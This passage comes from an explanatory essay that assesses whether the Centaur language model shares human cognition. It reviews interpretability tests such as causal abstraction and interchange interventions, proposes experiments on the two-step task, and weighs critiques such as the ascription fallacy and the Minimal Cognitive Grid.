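where S measures the similarity. They applied this to problems that a model had got wrong and a person had got right, pushing the hidden states in small steps and checking the answer every five steps. With scans from at least one of the ten people, they could correct every wrong answer in all six models they steered.

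That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the answers were "true" or "false", the procedure stopped as soon as the right one appeared, and success with any one person's scans was enough. The comparison with controls is more informative. Directions from real scans corrected more answers than random directions or directions computed from random signals, especially when the researchers allowed only small changes. An average of the successful directions also improved accuracy on new problems in four of the six models.

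Adding the brain-based objective to ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised accuracy by an average of 2.2% across ten models. The study's headline gain of 13% comes from comparing the best of five runs with and without brain data, for one model on a type of problem absent from the training set.

Brain scans may therefore contain information that helps models reason. But the steering worked better when Xiao and colleagues left out the regression's constant term, so the best direction did not simply move predicted activity towards recorded activity. They also state that the fine-tuning objective doesn't necessarily raise a model's overall alignment with people. Better reasoning after brain-guided training is thus weak evidence that a model has come to reason as people do.

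### Tracing human-like questionnaire answers

Human-like behaviour also has internal correlates outside games and logic. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave 14 Llama and Qwen models a person's answers to one questionnaire and had them predict that person's answers to six others. The questionnaires covered personality, mood, empathy and loneliness, and the data came from 272 Taiwanese students.

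The larger models reproduced the correlations between traits but exaggerated them. Hsu and colleagues measured this by the slope of the model's correlations against the human ones. If two human correlations are 0.2 and 0.4 and the model's are 0.3 and 0.6, the slope is 1.5. Slopes ranged from 0.52 to 1.53 for the models' answers, but only from 1.38 to 1.77 for answers that probes predicted from the hidden states. This suggests that small models contain information about people that does not appear in their answers.

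As a control, Hsu and colleagues generated artificial data with known correlations and found that the probing method inflates slopes when the data are noisy. They estimated that this inflation alone would produce slopes of 1.11 to 1.48 in the models they tested, so some of the gap between hidden states and answers may come from the method.

They also looked for a direction in the hidden states for each of 16 traits by comparing a model's activity on prompts describing someone high on the trait with its activity on prompts describing someone low on it. In the largest instruction-tuned model, the similarities between these directions correlated at 0.66 with the human correlations between traits. In the base models, this correlation never exceeded 0.14. Yet the largest base model exaggerated the human correlations in its answers, with a slope of 1.28. A model can therefore behave in a human-like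 way even when this method does not detect human-like geometry in its hidden states.

Hsu and colleagues added trait directions to the hidden states and recorded how the answers changed. In one model, pushing along one trait's direction changed answers about other traits in a pattern that weakly resembled the correlations between traits in people (r = 0.28, p = 0.009). With directions computed by the other method, the resemblance was not significant (r = 0.14, p = 0.216). They call this experiment exploratory and don't claim that the models use these directions to predict people's answers. To test that, they would have to change the directions while a model completes the original task and check whether its predictions change as expected.

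### Matching a network to an algorithm

Disabling a feature can show that a model's behaviour depends on it, but not what computation the feature is part of. Causal abstraction is a stricter test because it compares the network with a complete algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

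The planner from the two-step task shows how this works. In the base session, the best alien on planet M has a value of 0.75 and the best on planet S has 0.5. The planner prefers ship F, which is worth 0.675, to ship V, which is worth 0.575. In the source session, planet M's best alien has a value of 0.25. If researchers copy only this value into the base session, ship F is worth 0.325 and ship V 0.425, so the planner switches to ship V. They then run the network on both sessions, copy the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds planet M's value from the source run into the base run, and check whether the network also switches. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

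The value may involve many units, so researchers first transform the hidden state with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap some of the transformed numbers and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen numbers taken from φ(h_source))

Researchers usually train the map φ to make the swaps succeed as often as possible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this makes the test meaningless if φ can be any invertible function. Under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. These are mainly that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every answer is reachable from each layer. Since the hidden states identify the inputs, a flexible enough map can send each swapped state to one that gives the required answer,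 even if the network doesn't compute that answer the way the algorithm does.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this theorem as a stronger form of an old philosophical problem. Philosophers had worried that if computation is defined loosely enough, almost any physical system performs any computation. They had hoped that requiring the right causal relations would prevent this.

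The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues took an algorithm for working out who receives an object in a sentence and matched it perfectly to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. When φ was restricted to linear functions, the match was close only in a fully trained model. This restriction therefore makes the test informative again, but only if the network stores the relevant variables in linear form. Otherwise, the network would fail the test even if it used the algorithm.

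Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps are not entirely safe either. Suppose Centaur's hidden state includes two numbers. The first is −3 after a common flight and 3 after a rare one, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second determines which ship the model favours, V when it is negative and F when it is positive. In two sessions, these numbers are (−3, −1) and (3, −1), so the model favours ship V in both.

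The map can also combine the two numbers into their average and their difference, so that an experiment can swap only the average. The first session has an average of −2 and a difference of −2. Replacing its average with the second session's average of 1 changes the first session's state to (0, 2), and the model switches to ship F. The flight seems to control the choice, although the model doesn't use it, because the map has connected an unused record of the flight to an unrelated direction that changes the answer.

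Swaps can work even on a variable that the model doesn't normally use, and the researchers found a probable case of this in Llama 3.1 8B. When people add two-digit numbers, they carry a one if the last digits add up to more than nine. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, the researchers found a two-dimensional part of the hidden state where swaps controlled the carried digit. But removing that part only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. A successful swap therefore needs a removal test alongside it. Another check is to map where unaltered inputs lie. If the model uses the variable, inputs with different values of it should already lie in regions that produce different answers.

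### A test for Centaur

Researchers could use these methods to test whether Centaur plans in the two-step task, learns by habit, mixes the two or follows a stored rule. They would fit the habit-like learner and the planner to each session in Psych-101 to get a value for every ship and alien at every moment. They would then use some people's spaceship sessions to search Centaur's hidden states for a few linear dimensions that hold each value, and test the swaps on other people's magic-carpet sessions.

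The table shows how much four possible mechanisms would change the probability of boarding ship V. In the first three columns, all values and the boarding probability start at 0.5, and the swap raises one value to 0.75. In the last column, the player has just found treasure after a rare flight on ship V, and the swap changes only the record of the flight, from rare to common. As before, planning makes up 39% of the mixture.

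| Mechanism | Raise alien G's value, V rarely flies to planet M | Raise alien G's value, V usually flies to planet M | Raise ship V's value | Change the record of the last flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | −0.12 | +0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Habit-like learner | 0 | 0 | +0.28 | 0 |
| Mixture | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.18 | 0 |
| Stored rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.24 |

The stored rule, "change ships after treasure on the unlikely planet", has the same probabilities as the planner but doesn't use alien values, so swapping those values has no effect. The change of sign between the first two columns is the clearest evidence of planning, because it requires the model to combine an alien's value with the flight probabilities. Researchers can produce the second situation by swapping the ships' names throughout a transcript, which keeps the text familiar to the model.

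Linear maps can still mislead, so the researchers would also remove each set of dimensions and measure how much this worsens Centaur's predictions of people's behaviour. They would repeat the whole search on Llama, on a network with random weights and on the copy of Llama trained on random choices. A search for a deliberately wrong algorithm, such as a planner with reversed flight probabilities, should fail on the original transcripts.

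Nobody can swap an alien's value in a person's brain, but researchers could approximate this by telling players between two rounds that alien G has just given treasure to someone else. The news would raise alien G's value without the player boarding either ship. A planner should then become more likely to choose the ship that usually flies to planet M, while a habit-like learner's choices should not change. The researchers would insert the same sentence into Centaur's transcript and compare the change in its choices with the change in the players' choices. They would then remove Centaur's alien-value dimensions and check whether its response to the news disappears.

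If Centaur and people share a mechanism, the swaps should change Centaur's predictions about as much as each player's own mixture implies, and alien values should have larger effects for players who plan more. Centaur should respond to the news about alien G as those players do, and removing the value dimensions should make its predictions of their choices less accurate.

If the critics are right that Centaur's fit comes from patterns in the record of choices and outcomes, value swaps that work in the spaceship sessions should fail in the magic-carpet sessions, and removing the dimensions should reduce its accuracy only slightly. Changing recent choices and outcomes would still affect its predictions, but not in the way that either learner requires.

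Llama might also pass, which is plausible because its predecessor has prediction-error features. If it does, the computation existed before fine-tuning, and training on human choices at most changed how strongly the model relies on it.

Removing the same dimensions could help explain the brain scores, just as removing word length explained the match with the auditory cortex. Researchers would first have to subtract whatever the recorded choices and outcomes can predict. They would then remove the ship and alien values from both models' hidden states and predict the accumbens again. If Centaur's remaining lead over Llama came from values that it uses to predict choices, removing those values should shrink the lead much more than removing equally active dimensions unrelated to value. If the lead stayed the same, fine-tuning would have improved the match with the brain through something other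 than the values that drive choices in either learner.

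## What shared cognition would require

Passing the swap tests would be good evidence that Centaur shares a mechanism with people in one game. Researchers could still disagree about whether to call this shared cognition, because they have different standards for how closely a model must match a person.

### How much has to match

The weakest standard requires only that the model produce the same outputs as people from the same inputs. A model of the two-step task meets this standard if it chooses each ship as often as a person would after any possible history of flights and treasures. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished this weak equivalence from strong equivalence, which also requires the model to use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Some researchers add physical constraints, the limits that human brains and bodies place on any algorithm they run.

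The three standards roughly follow the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing any information-processing system: what it computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and how its hardware carries them out.

| Standard | What must match in the two-step task | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs and outputs | How often the player boards each ship after any history | Behavioural fit, simulated sessions |
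| Same algorithm | Whether alien values and flight probabilities produce the choice | Interventions, patterns in response times |
| Same physical constraints | A memory for only a few items, a brain's speed and wiring | Tests of memory load, anatomy, timing |

No one can require a model to meet every constraint. Da Pelo and colleagues quote Pylyshyn's point that a model with no constraints can be any program with the right outputs, while one that meets all of them is a whole human being. They also quote Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's joke that the best material model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat". They therefore place models on a continuum between these extremes.

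They object that the Centaur team assumes functionalism without defending it. Functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960, is the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, which other states it leads to and what behaviour it contributes to. On this view, the expectation that alien G will give treasure could exist in neurons or in silicon, as long as treasure from G strengthens the expectation and the expectation makes the player favour ships that fly to G's planet.

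A mental state's functional role includes its relations to other internal states, so most functionalists require more than matching outputs. A network that follows a stored rule for switching ships has no state that plays the role of an expectation about alien G, so a functionalist would deny that it shares the planner's expectation, even if the two always chose the same ship. Da Pelo and colleagues define functionalism in much the same way, but say their target is a radical version, close to behaviourism, in which only outputs count. A functionalist could accept their objection and still conclude that Centaur plans as people do, if swap tests found internal states with the right roles.

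### The ascription fallacy

Da Pelo and colleagues' central argument is easier to assess as a list of premises and a conclusion. Applied to the two-step task, the reasoning they reject is:

1. A theory of planning explains how people produce a certain pattern of choices.
2. Centaur produces the same pattern.
3. Systems that produce the same pattern produce it in the same way.
4. So the theory of planning also explains how Centaur produces it.

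People who make this argument usually leave out the third statement, which the conclusion needs. The third statement is false as a general claim, because the "clock" and "pizza" networks both add correctly but by different steps, and a stored rule can imitate a planner. The version that starts from brain scores has the same problem, since the planner and the mistaken planner had identical hidden states but favoured opposite ships.

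Yet people often make this inference about each other, and it usually works. If one player switches ships because they planned, we can reasonably suspect that another player who switches in the same situations planned too. Two people have similar brains and upbringings, which makes the third statement far more likely to hold between them. Centaur lacks most of this common background, and its training on people's choices could also explain the match.

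The charge of ascription fallacy applies more to some of what people have said about Centaur than to the published article. Binz and colleagues fitted a model that mixes habit and planning to Centaur's simulated choices, and described its simulated players as varying in how inclined they were to plan. This is harmless as a summary of the choices. They don't conclude that Centaur computes the value of each ship, which would be the ascription fallacy.

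The opposite inference, from different mechanisms to different cognition, is just as weak. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that attention, memory and backpropagation (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training) work very differently from anything in the brain. But different hardware can run the same algorithm, just as different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A person with a pencil and a computer program can both multiply alien values by flight probabilities and add the results. The architecture alone therefore can't show that Centaur does not plan.

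### Correlation as graded evidence

Olivia Guest, who called Centaur's predictions a red herring, had already made a more general case with Andrea Martin. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) reconstructs a common argument in studies that compare networks with brains. Its premises are that a model does what people do if it correlates with human behaviour or brain data, and that the model being studied correlates with such data. The conclusion is that this model does what people do.

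The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin see no grounds for its first premise. They think researchers can defend only the reverse, that a model will correlate with human data if it does what people do. Inferring the mechanism from the correlation is then a fallacy called affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when someone may have washed the street.

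They also argue that researchers don't really believe the conditional, because they don't accept what follows from it. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. The network isn't doing what people do, so by the same conditional it shouldn't correlate with human data. Researchers instead conclude that the network needs better training or a better design.

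Guest and Martin compare a model and a brain to two clocks with identical faces, one driven by gears and the other by a chip. Both show the time, but nobody can learn how the gears work by studying the chip.

Scientists seldom need a deduction, though, and Guest and Martin say in a footnote that they don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. As graded evidence, the inference takes this form:

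odds after the result = odds before × P(result | shared mechanism) / P(result | no shared mechanism)

The fraction uses the conditional in the direction Guest and Martin defend, from a shared mechanism to a correlation. A correlation is evidence for a shared mechanism if the fraction is above 1, and that evidence is stronger when models without the mechanism would rarely produce the same correlation. The table uses invented probabilities and starts from a 10% chance that Centaur and people share a mechanism.

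| Result | Probability if shared | Probability if not shared | Chance of a shared mechanism afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good fit to choices | 0.90 | 0.80 | 11% |
| Good fit, then successful value swaps | 0.80 for the swaps | 0.10 for the swaps | 50% |
| Good fit, then failed value swaps | 0.20 for the failure | 0.90 for the failure | 3% |

The model's good fit to human choices is very weak evidence of shared cognition, because training pushes any sufficiently flexible model towards such a fit. A higher brain score could in principle be stronger evidence, because brain activity was not a training target, but event types and recorded outcomes can also raise the score without a shared mechanism. Researchers also cannot multiply the fractions for all the favourable results as if they were independent. For example, the response-time result adds very little because it follows largely from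 the fit to choices.

Guest and Martin doubt that probability solves the problem, arguing that probabilistic inference faces the same constraints because its premises also have to be true of the world. This is a fair objection to merely weakening the conditional to "if a model correlates with human data, it probably does what people do". The calculation above doesn't assume that conditional, but it does require estimates of how rival mechanisms would perform, which is why the missing control models matter so much.

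This way of weighing evidence also clarifies the complaint by Bowers and colleagues that Centaur has not faced severe tests. A severe test is one that a model would probably fail if it lacked the mechanism being tested for. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post on their argument, gives an example from vision. People classify an object differently when its parts swap places, so that what was above is now below. A network that had done as well as people until then kept its old classification. It had apparently learned only the parts, which were enough for its training images, and not their arrangement.

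### The Minimal Cognitive Grid

Da Pelo and colleagues want a standard between matching outputs and copying a brain, and they express it as a number. Their Minimal Cognitive Grid scores a model from 0 to 1 on structure (whether it works as a cognitive theory requires), generality (how many kinds of ability it covers) and performance match (how closely its behaviour resembles people's). Structure counts for as much as the other two combined. Centaur's score is

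0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

For structure, they took four requirements from the standard theory of how people play the two-step task and scored each 1 or 0.

| Requirement | Weight | Centaur | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns step by step from feedback | 1/3 | 0 | Its parameters don't change during the task |
| Plans with the flight probabilities | 1/3 | 0 | It has no explicit representation of them |
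| Holds only a few items in memory | 1/6 | 0 | Its context window has no comparable limit |
| Keeps information until the outcome | 1/6 | 1 | It can refer back to the whole transcript |

They then divide the weight of the unmet requirements by the weight of the met ones, add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and invert and rescale the result. These steps largely cancel out. If S is the total weight of the requirements that a model meets, the structure score is

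(S + 0.01) / 1.01

so Centaur's 0.17 is simply the one-sixth weight of the requirement it meets.

The generality score is the average of a score for cognitive abilities and a score for sensory and motor abilities. Centaur gets 0.75 for cognitive abilities, with full marks for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language and none for vision. It gets 0 for sensory and motor abilities, as any text-only model would, so no text-only model can score above 0.5 for generality.

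The performance score has a more serious flaw. For accuracy, Da Pelo and colleagues needed a human baseline, and used a conventional model of the two-step task from the Centaur team's own code. Fitted to some of the magic-carpet players and tested on others, it had an NLL of 0.588. They then calculated

accuracy = 1 / (1 + |0.51 − 0.58|) = 0.93

This formula penalises any distance from the baseline, so Centaur loses points for predicting people better than the conventional model does. Plain Llama, with an NLL of 0.63, would score 0.95, which is higher than Centaur's score. Random guessing would score 0.90, so this measure of accuracy can't support much of a conclusion.

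In the original comparison, the same kind of model as the baseline had an NLL of 0.61 with parameters reused from the spaceship game. Namazova and colleagues objected to this reuse. Fitting the parameters to magic-carpet players closes only about a fifth of the gap to Centaur's 0.51, so most of Centaur's lead on this task has some other cause. Fitting each player separately might close more of the gap.

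The rest of the performance score comes from errors. Da Pelo and colleagues treat pure planning as the best strategy and any reliance on habit as an error. They give Centaur full marks because its simulated players mixed planning and habit much as people do. In the simulations by Kool and colleagues, however, planners earned no more than habit-like learners, so it is doubtful that relying on habit is an error in this game.

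To check the result, Da Pelo and colleagues varied each weight by 30%. The overall score ranged from 0.32 to 0.51, and Centaur stayed on what they call the functional side of the scale. But they didn't vary the judgements being weighted. If Centaur got a 1 for planning, its score would rise to 0.59, just across their boundary into the structural side. With a 1 for learning as well, it would score 0.75.

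The conventional two-step model would score at least 0.54 on the same grid, even with zeros for generality and human-like errors, because it contains the learning and planning steps that the grid requires. That score is reasonable if the grid is meant to measure how closely a model follows a particular theory. But the grid would measure likeness to people only as far as the theory is right about them, and Hare and Feher da Silva's results show that researchers still disagree about how people play this game.

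### The zeros for planning and learning

Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur a score of zero for planning without inspecting its hidden states. They argue that Centaur produces its choice probabilities in a single pass through the network, and that any planning-like behaviour "emerges" from this pass without the mechanism the theory specifies.

A single pass through 80 layers could contain that mechanism, because planning in this game takes a few multiplications and additions, which a neural network can carry out or approximate. Neither Centaur nor a human brain represents the flight probabilities explicitly if "explicit" means that someone wrote them in as a labelled variable. Centaur might still represent them explicitly in the sense that it stores them in its hidden states and uses them to weigh the aliens' values, but only an experiment can show whether it does. Until someone runs one,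 the entry for planning should be "unknown", and the overall score somewhere between 0.42 and 0.59.

Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur a 0 for learning because they define learning as a change in the model's parameters during the task, and Centaur's weights are frozen. But in the theory they cite, feedback changes the value of each action by a fraction α of the prediction error, and α is a parameter of the learner that stays fixed throughout the game. In Centaur, the changing values could correspond to a hidden state. Language models can adjust their answers to information in their input without any change in their weights, which researchers call in-context learning, and Llama 3 70B has features that behave like prediction errors. Da Pelo and colleagues already count the transcript as Centaur's memory when they give it a 1 for keeping information, so it is hard to see why learning from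 the transcript can't count as learning.

There is a better argument for the zero. The update rule gives exactly the same value as a weighted average of all past outcomes:

value after n outcomes = (1 − α)ⁿ × starting value + α Σᵢ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is 1 if the i-th visit to the alien brought treasure and 0 if it didn't. Suppose α and the starting value are both 0.5 and the outcomes are treasure, nothing, treasure. Updating the value after each visit gives 0.75, 0.375 and then 0.6875. The weighted average is also 0.0625 + 0.125 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.6875. A learner that updates a running value can forget the individual outcomes, while a transformer can average the whole list again each time. Both would make the same choices, but they would use different algorithms and so fail the test of strong equivalence.

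A person who has played the game can also remember some of what they learned the next day, but Centaur retains nothing from the game once the transcript is no longer in its input.

The zero for memory limits has the best support, because Centaur recalled up to 256 digits. Memory limits also affect planning, since people rely less on planning when something else occupies their working memory, as Da Pelo and colleagues note. Researchers could ask players to remember a string of digits while they choose ships, and add the same string to Centaur's transcript. If people shifted towards habit and Centaur's predictions did not, Centaur's lack of a memory limit would matter in this game as well as in memory tests.

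### Behaviour without cognition

Orr and colleagues come from a tradition that builds cognitive architectures, computer programs that implement a theory of the mind's fixed parts. The best known are Soar and ACT-R. Orr and colleagues praise Centaur's dataset and ease of use, but argue that the model leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards "a unified model of behavior *sans* cognition".

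Orr and colleagues' main argument is that a theory of cognition has to specify mechanisms, and Centaur specifies none. A theory with mechanisms also rules out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, or long lists to be recalled better than short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could reproduce such patterns if its training data contained them.

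Fine-tuning can fit nearly any behaviour, but the trained model, Centaur, does give some patterns of choice a low probability. It does so because those patterns are rare in its training data, whereas ACT-R excludes certain patterns before anyone collects data. A method this flexible would probably fit people's choices with or without a shared mechanism, so its success is only weak evidence for one.

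Critics of Centaur ask what would have been refuted if it had predicted people badly. The fault could lie in the data, the fine-tuning, the transformer design or any of 70 billion parameters, and none of these is a claim about the mind. The critics conclude that Centaur "isn't even wrong", a physicist's insult for ideas that nothing could refute. This criticism doesn't apply to every use of the model. For example, comparing Centaur with a copy trained on random choices could refute the claim that learning human choices improved its brain score, though this would test a claim about training rather than a theory of how people think.

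Orr and colleagues also reassess Centaur against Newell's twelve criteria for a theory of cognition and find that it clearly satisfies three. By their account, the Centaur team had called it the first model to satisfy most of the twelve.

| Their verdict on Centaur | Newell's criteria |
|---|---|
| Yes | Uses vast knowledge; copes with errors and the unexpected; uses language |
| Maybe | Integrates diverse knowledge |
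| No | Adapts its behaviour to almost any environment; has a sense of self; learns from its environment; could exist in a brain |
| Unspecified | Operates in real time; behaves rationally |
| Unknown | Develops its abilities; could arise through evolution |

Two of the "no" verdicts, on adapting and on learning, depend on Centaur's weights being frozen, as does its zero for learning in the Minimal Cognitive Grid. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that new knowledge can still enter through the model's input. Someone who counted in-context learning could change both verdicts to "yes", but the total would then be five of twelve, still less than a majority.

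They also object that people in the original experiments saw colours and pressed buttons, while Centaur processed sentences about colours and button presses. The team has not given the text versions to people, so nobody knows whether people would respond the same way or use the same mental processes. This would be fairly easy to test for many of the 160 experiments. If people's choices changed a lot in the text version, Centaur would be predicting behaviour in one task from a description of another.

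### Prediction and explanation

Bowers and colleagues argue that even if Centaur behaved like a person in every test, that would leave open why people behave as they do, which is the main question for cognitive scientists. A model can predict behaviour without explaining it. For example, a table of how often past players boarded the same ship again, with one row for each combination of flight and outcome, would predict the next player's choices fairly well but wouldn't explain how players decide.

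Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a way to match the credit a model gets to the evidence. Wang distinguishes predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it, and explaining it by identifying what actually produced or shaped it. A system could predict a choice from correlations and then add a convincing story about loss aversion without explaining the choice. Wang credits models like Centaur with prediction.

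Wang argues that to earn credit for an explanation, researchers should say exactly what it is meant to explain, show that weaker rivals would fail the same test, use evidence suited to what they are explaining, and limit their conclusion to the tasks and people they tested. Suppose a model's explanation is that people turn down a gamble because losses weigh more heavily for them than gains. A general dislike of risk could produce the same refusal. To distinguish the two, researchers could describe the same gamble once as a possible loss and once as a smaller gain. The description should change people's choices if they are more sensitive to losses, but not if they only have a general dislike of risk.

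For Centaur, the claim to test could be that players weigh alien values by flight probabilities, with the stored rule as one rival explanation. Swapping alien values inside the model would provide suitable evidence about Centaur, but Wang's standard also requires evidence about people, because a model can encode losses even if the person it is predicting didn't base their choice on them. Telling human players that alien G has just given treasure to someone else would provide that evidence. Success would justify a conclusion about this game only.

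Wang accepts that accurate prediction is a central scientific achievement in itself, as long as nobody calls it explanation. Lin (2023), commenting on an earlier critique of neural networks by Bowers and colleagues, expects the dispute to prompt work that reconciles predictive and explanatory models. CORE, the small network built from psychological principles, is one attempt to reconcile the two.

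### Finding a theory with Centaur's help

Binz and colleagues' best answer to these objections is a case study in which Centaur helps researchers find an explanation but does not itself have to be an explanation. In the experiment, people chose between two products. Four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, had rated each product as good or bad.

The team first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason in text, to explain people's choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert. The team turned this rule into a formal model and compared it with others by the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

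AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability that the model gives to the data. Lower is better. The new rule had an AIC of 181.7, which was better than the three strategies in the original study but far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

This gap showed the team that the rule had missed a pattern in people's choices. When a simple model makes a bad prediction, researchers often can't tell whether the model is wrong or the person chose at random. If Centaur predicts the same choice well, the choice probably wasn't random. The team therefore used a method called scientific regret minimisation, examining the ten choices where Centaur's advantage over the rule was largest. In all ten, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was backed by a better expert.

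In one such case, the best and worst experts liked product A, and everyone except the best expert liked product B. The rule always picks B, by three ratings to two. The team replaced it with a weighted average of two strategies. One counts every expert equally, and the other gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With a share σ for the unequal weights, product A's advantage is

σ × (1.125 − 0.875) + (1 − σ) × (2 − 3) = 1.25σ − 1

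so a person with σ above 0.8 leans towards A. The revised model had an AIC of 71.7, practically the same as Centaur's 72.5, and anyone can understand it.

The case study makes a good argument for using Centaur as a research tool, whether or not it shares human cognition. Centaur only had to predict well. The explanation is in the short formula, which researchers can test and reject without knowing how Centaur works. Bowers and colleagues and Orr and colleagues could accept this use of the model without giving up any of their objections.

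But the result is less certain than the AIC suggests. The team revised the model after inspecting the choices it failed to predict, and the article doesn't report testing the revised model on new participants. The team also analysed only people left out of Centaur's training, which implies that Centaur was trained on other participants in the same experiment. Centaur might be a less reliable guide to an experiment it wasn't trained on.

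The psychological conclusion is also open to question. Binz and colleagues write that people combine simple strategies "as opposed to following a weighted-additive strategy", which means adding up the experts' ratings, with more weight for better experts. But an average of two weighted sums is also a weighted sum. With σ at 0.9, the revised model gives the experts weights of 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125. The weighted-additive model in the original study used 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the two models differ only in how steeply the weights fall. A person who blends two strategies would make the same choices as a person who trusts the best expert much more than the others, so the better description that Centaur helped the team find doesn't show which process produced the choices.

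### When a network model explains a brain

A more ambitious defence would be that a network can itself be an explanation. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that some networks do explain parts of the brain, mainly using the example of the primate visual system. They start from the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver's requirement that the variables in a model correspond to parts and activities of the real mechanism, and that the relations between those variables correspond to causal relations between the parts.

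Cao and Yamins reject the common criticism that artificial networks fail this requirement because their units differ so much from neurons. They reply that every neuroscientist leaves out details and that no two brains are identical. They argue that a model may omit whatever makes no difference to the ability it is supposed to explain, and they propose two checks on whether it has omitted too much.

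One requirement is that the model must produce the behaviour in question when given new examples of the kind of input the real system receives. Namazova and colleagues similarly call generating behaviour a hallmark of cognitive models. Centaur does generate behaviour, but its simulated players adapted poorly in some games, and it receives text where people see pictures on a screen.

Because a model has to run, there is also a limit to how coarse its description can be. Cao and Yamins doubt that a model of vision could work at all if it replaced each brain area with a single unit. The brain data in Centaur's main analysis are averages over whole regions, so even a perfect match with them would leave out most of the detail that a working mechanism would need.

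For their other check, Cao and Yamins propose comparing a model with a brain using the same kind of mathematical transformation that researchers use to predict one animal's neurons from another's. Researchers need a transformation even between animals because individual neurons don't correspond one to one. The similarity between two individuals then serves as the baseline. In vision, researchers can also pair early layers of a network with early visual areas and later layers with later areas. Centaur's analysis has no such pairing, because the regression can use the same layer to predict every region.

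Cao and Yamins later proposed the contravariance principle, which gives *Contravariance Theory* (2026) its name, as a reason to expect networks and brains to converge. It holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that both solve a hard task are more likely to work alike. By this reasoning, the two-step task is a poor place to look for shared mechanisms, since habit, planning and stored rules can all handle it. Centaur's task, predicting people's behaviour across 160 experiments, is much harder. But it differs from the tasks those people were doing, so the principle gives little reason to expect Centaur to have found the same solutions they did.

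One experiment could address this mismatch and provide the missing baseline for the brain scores. Researchers could scan several people while they watch the same recorded session of the two-step task and predict the player's next choice, as Centaur does. Everyone would see the same flights and treasures, so researchers could measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. If that score were about 0.40 and Centaur's 0.37, Centaur would predict a person's brain activity nearly as well as another person's brain activity does. If the score between people were 0.70, Centaur's hidden states would lack much of what people's brains have in common during the task, or at least a linear regression could not recover it.
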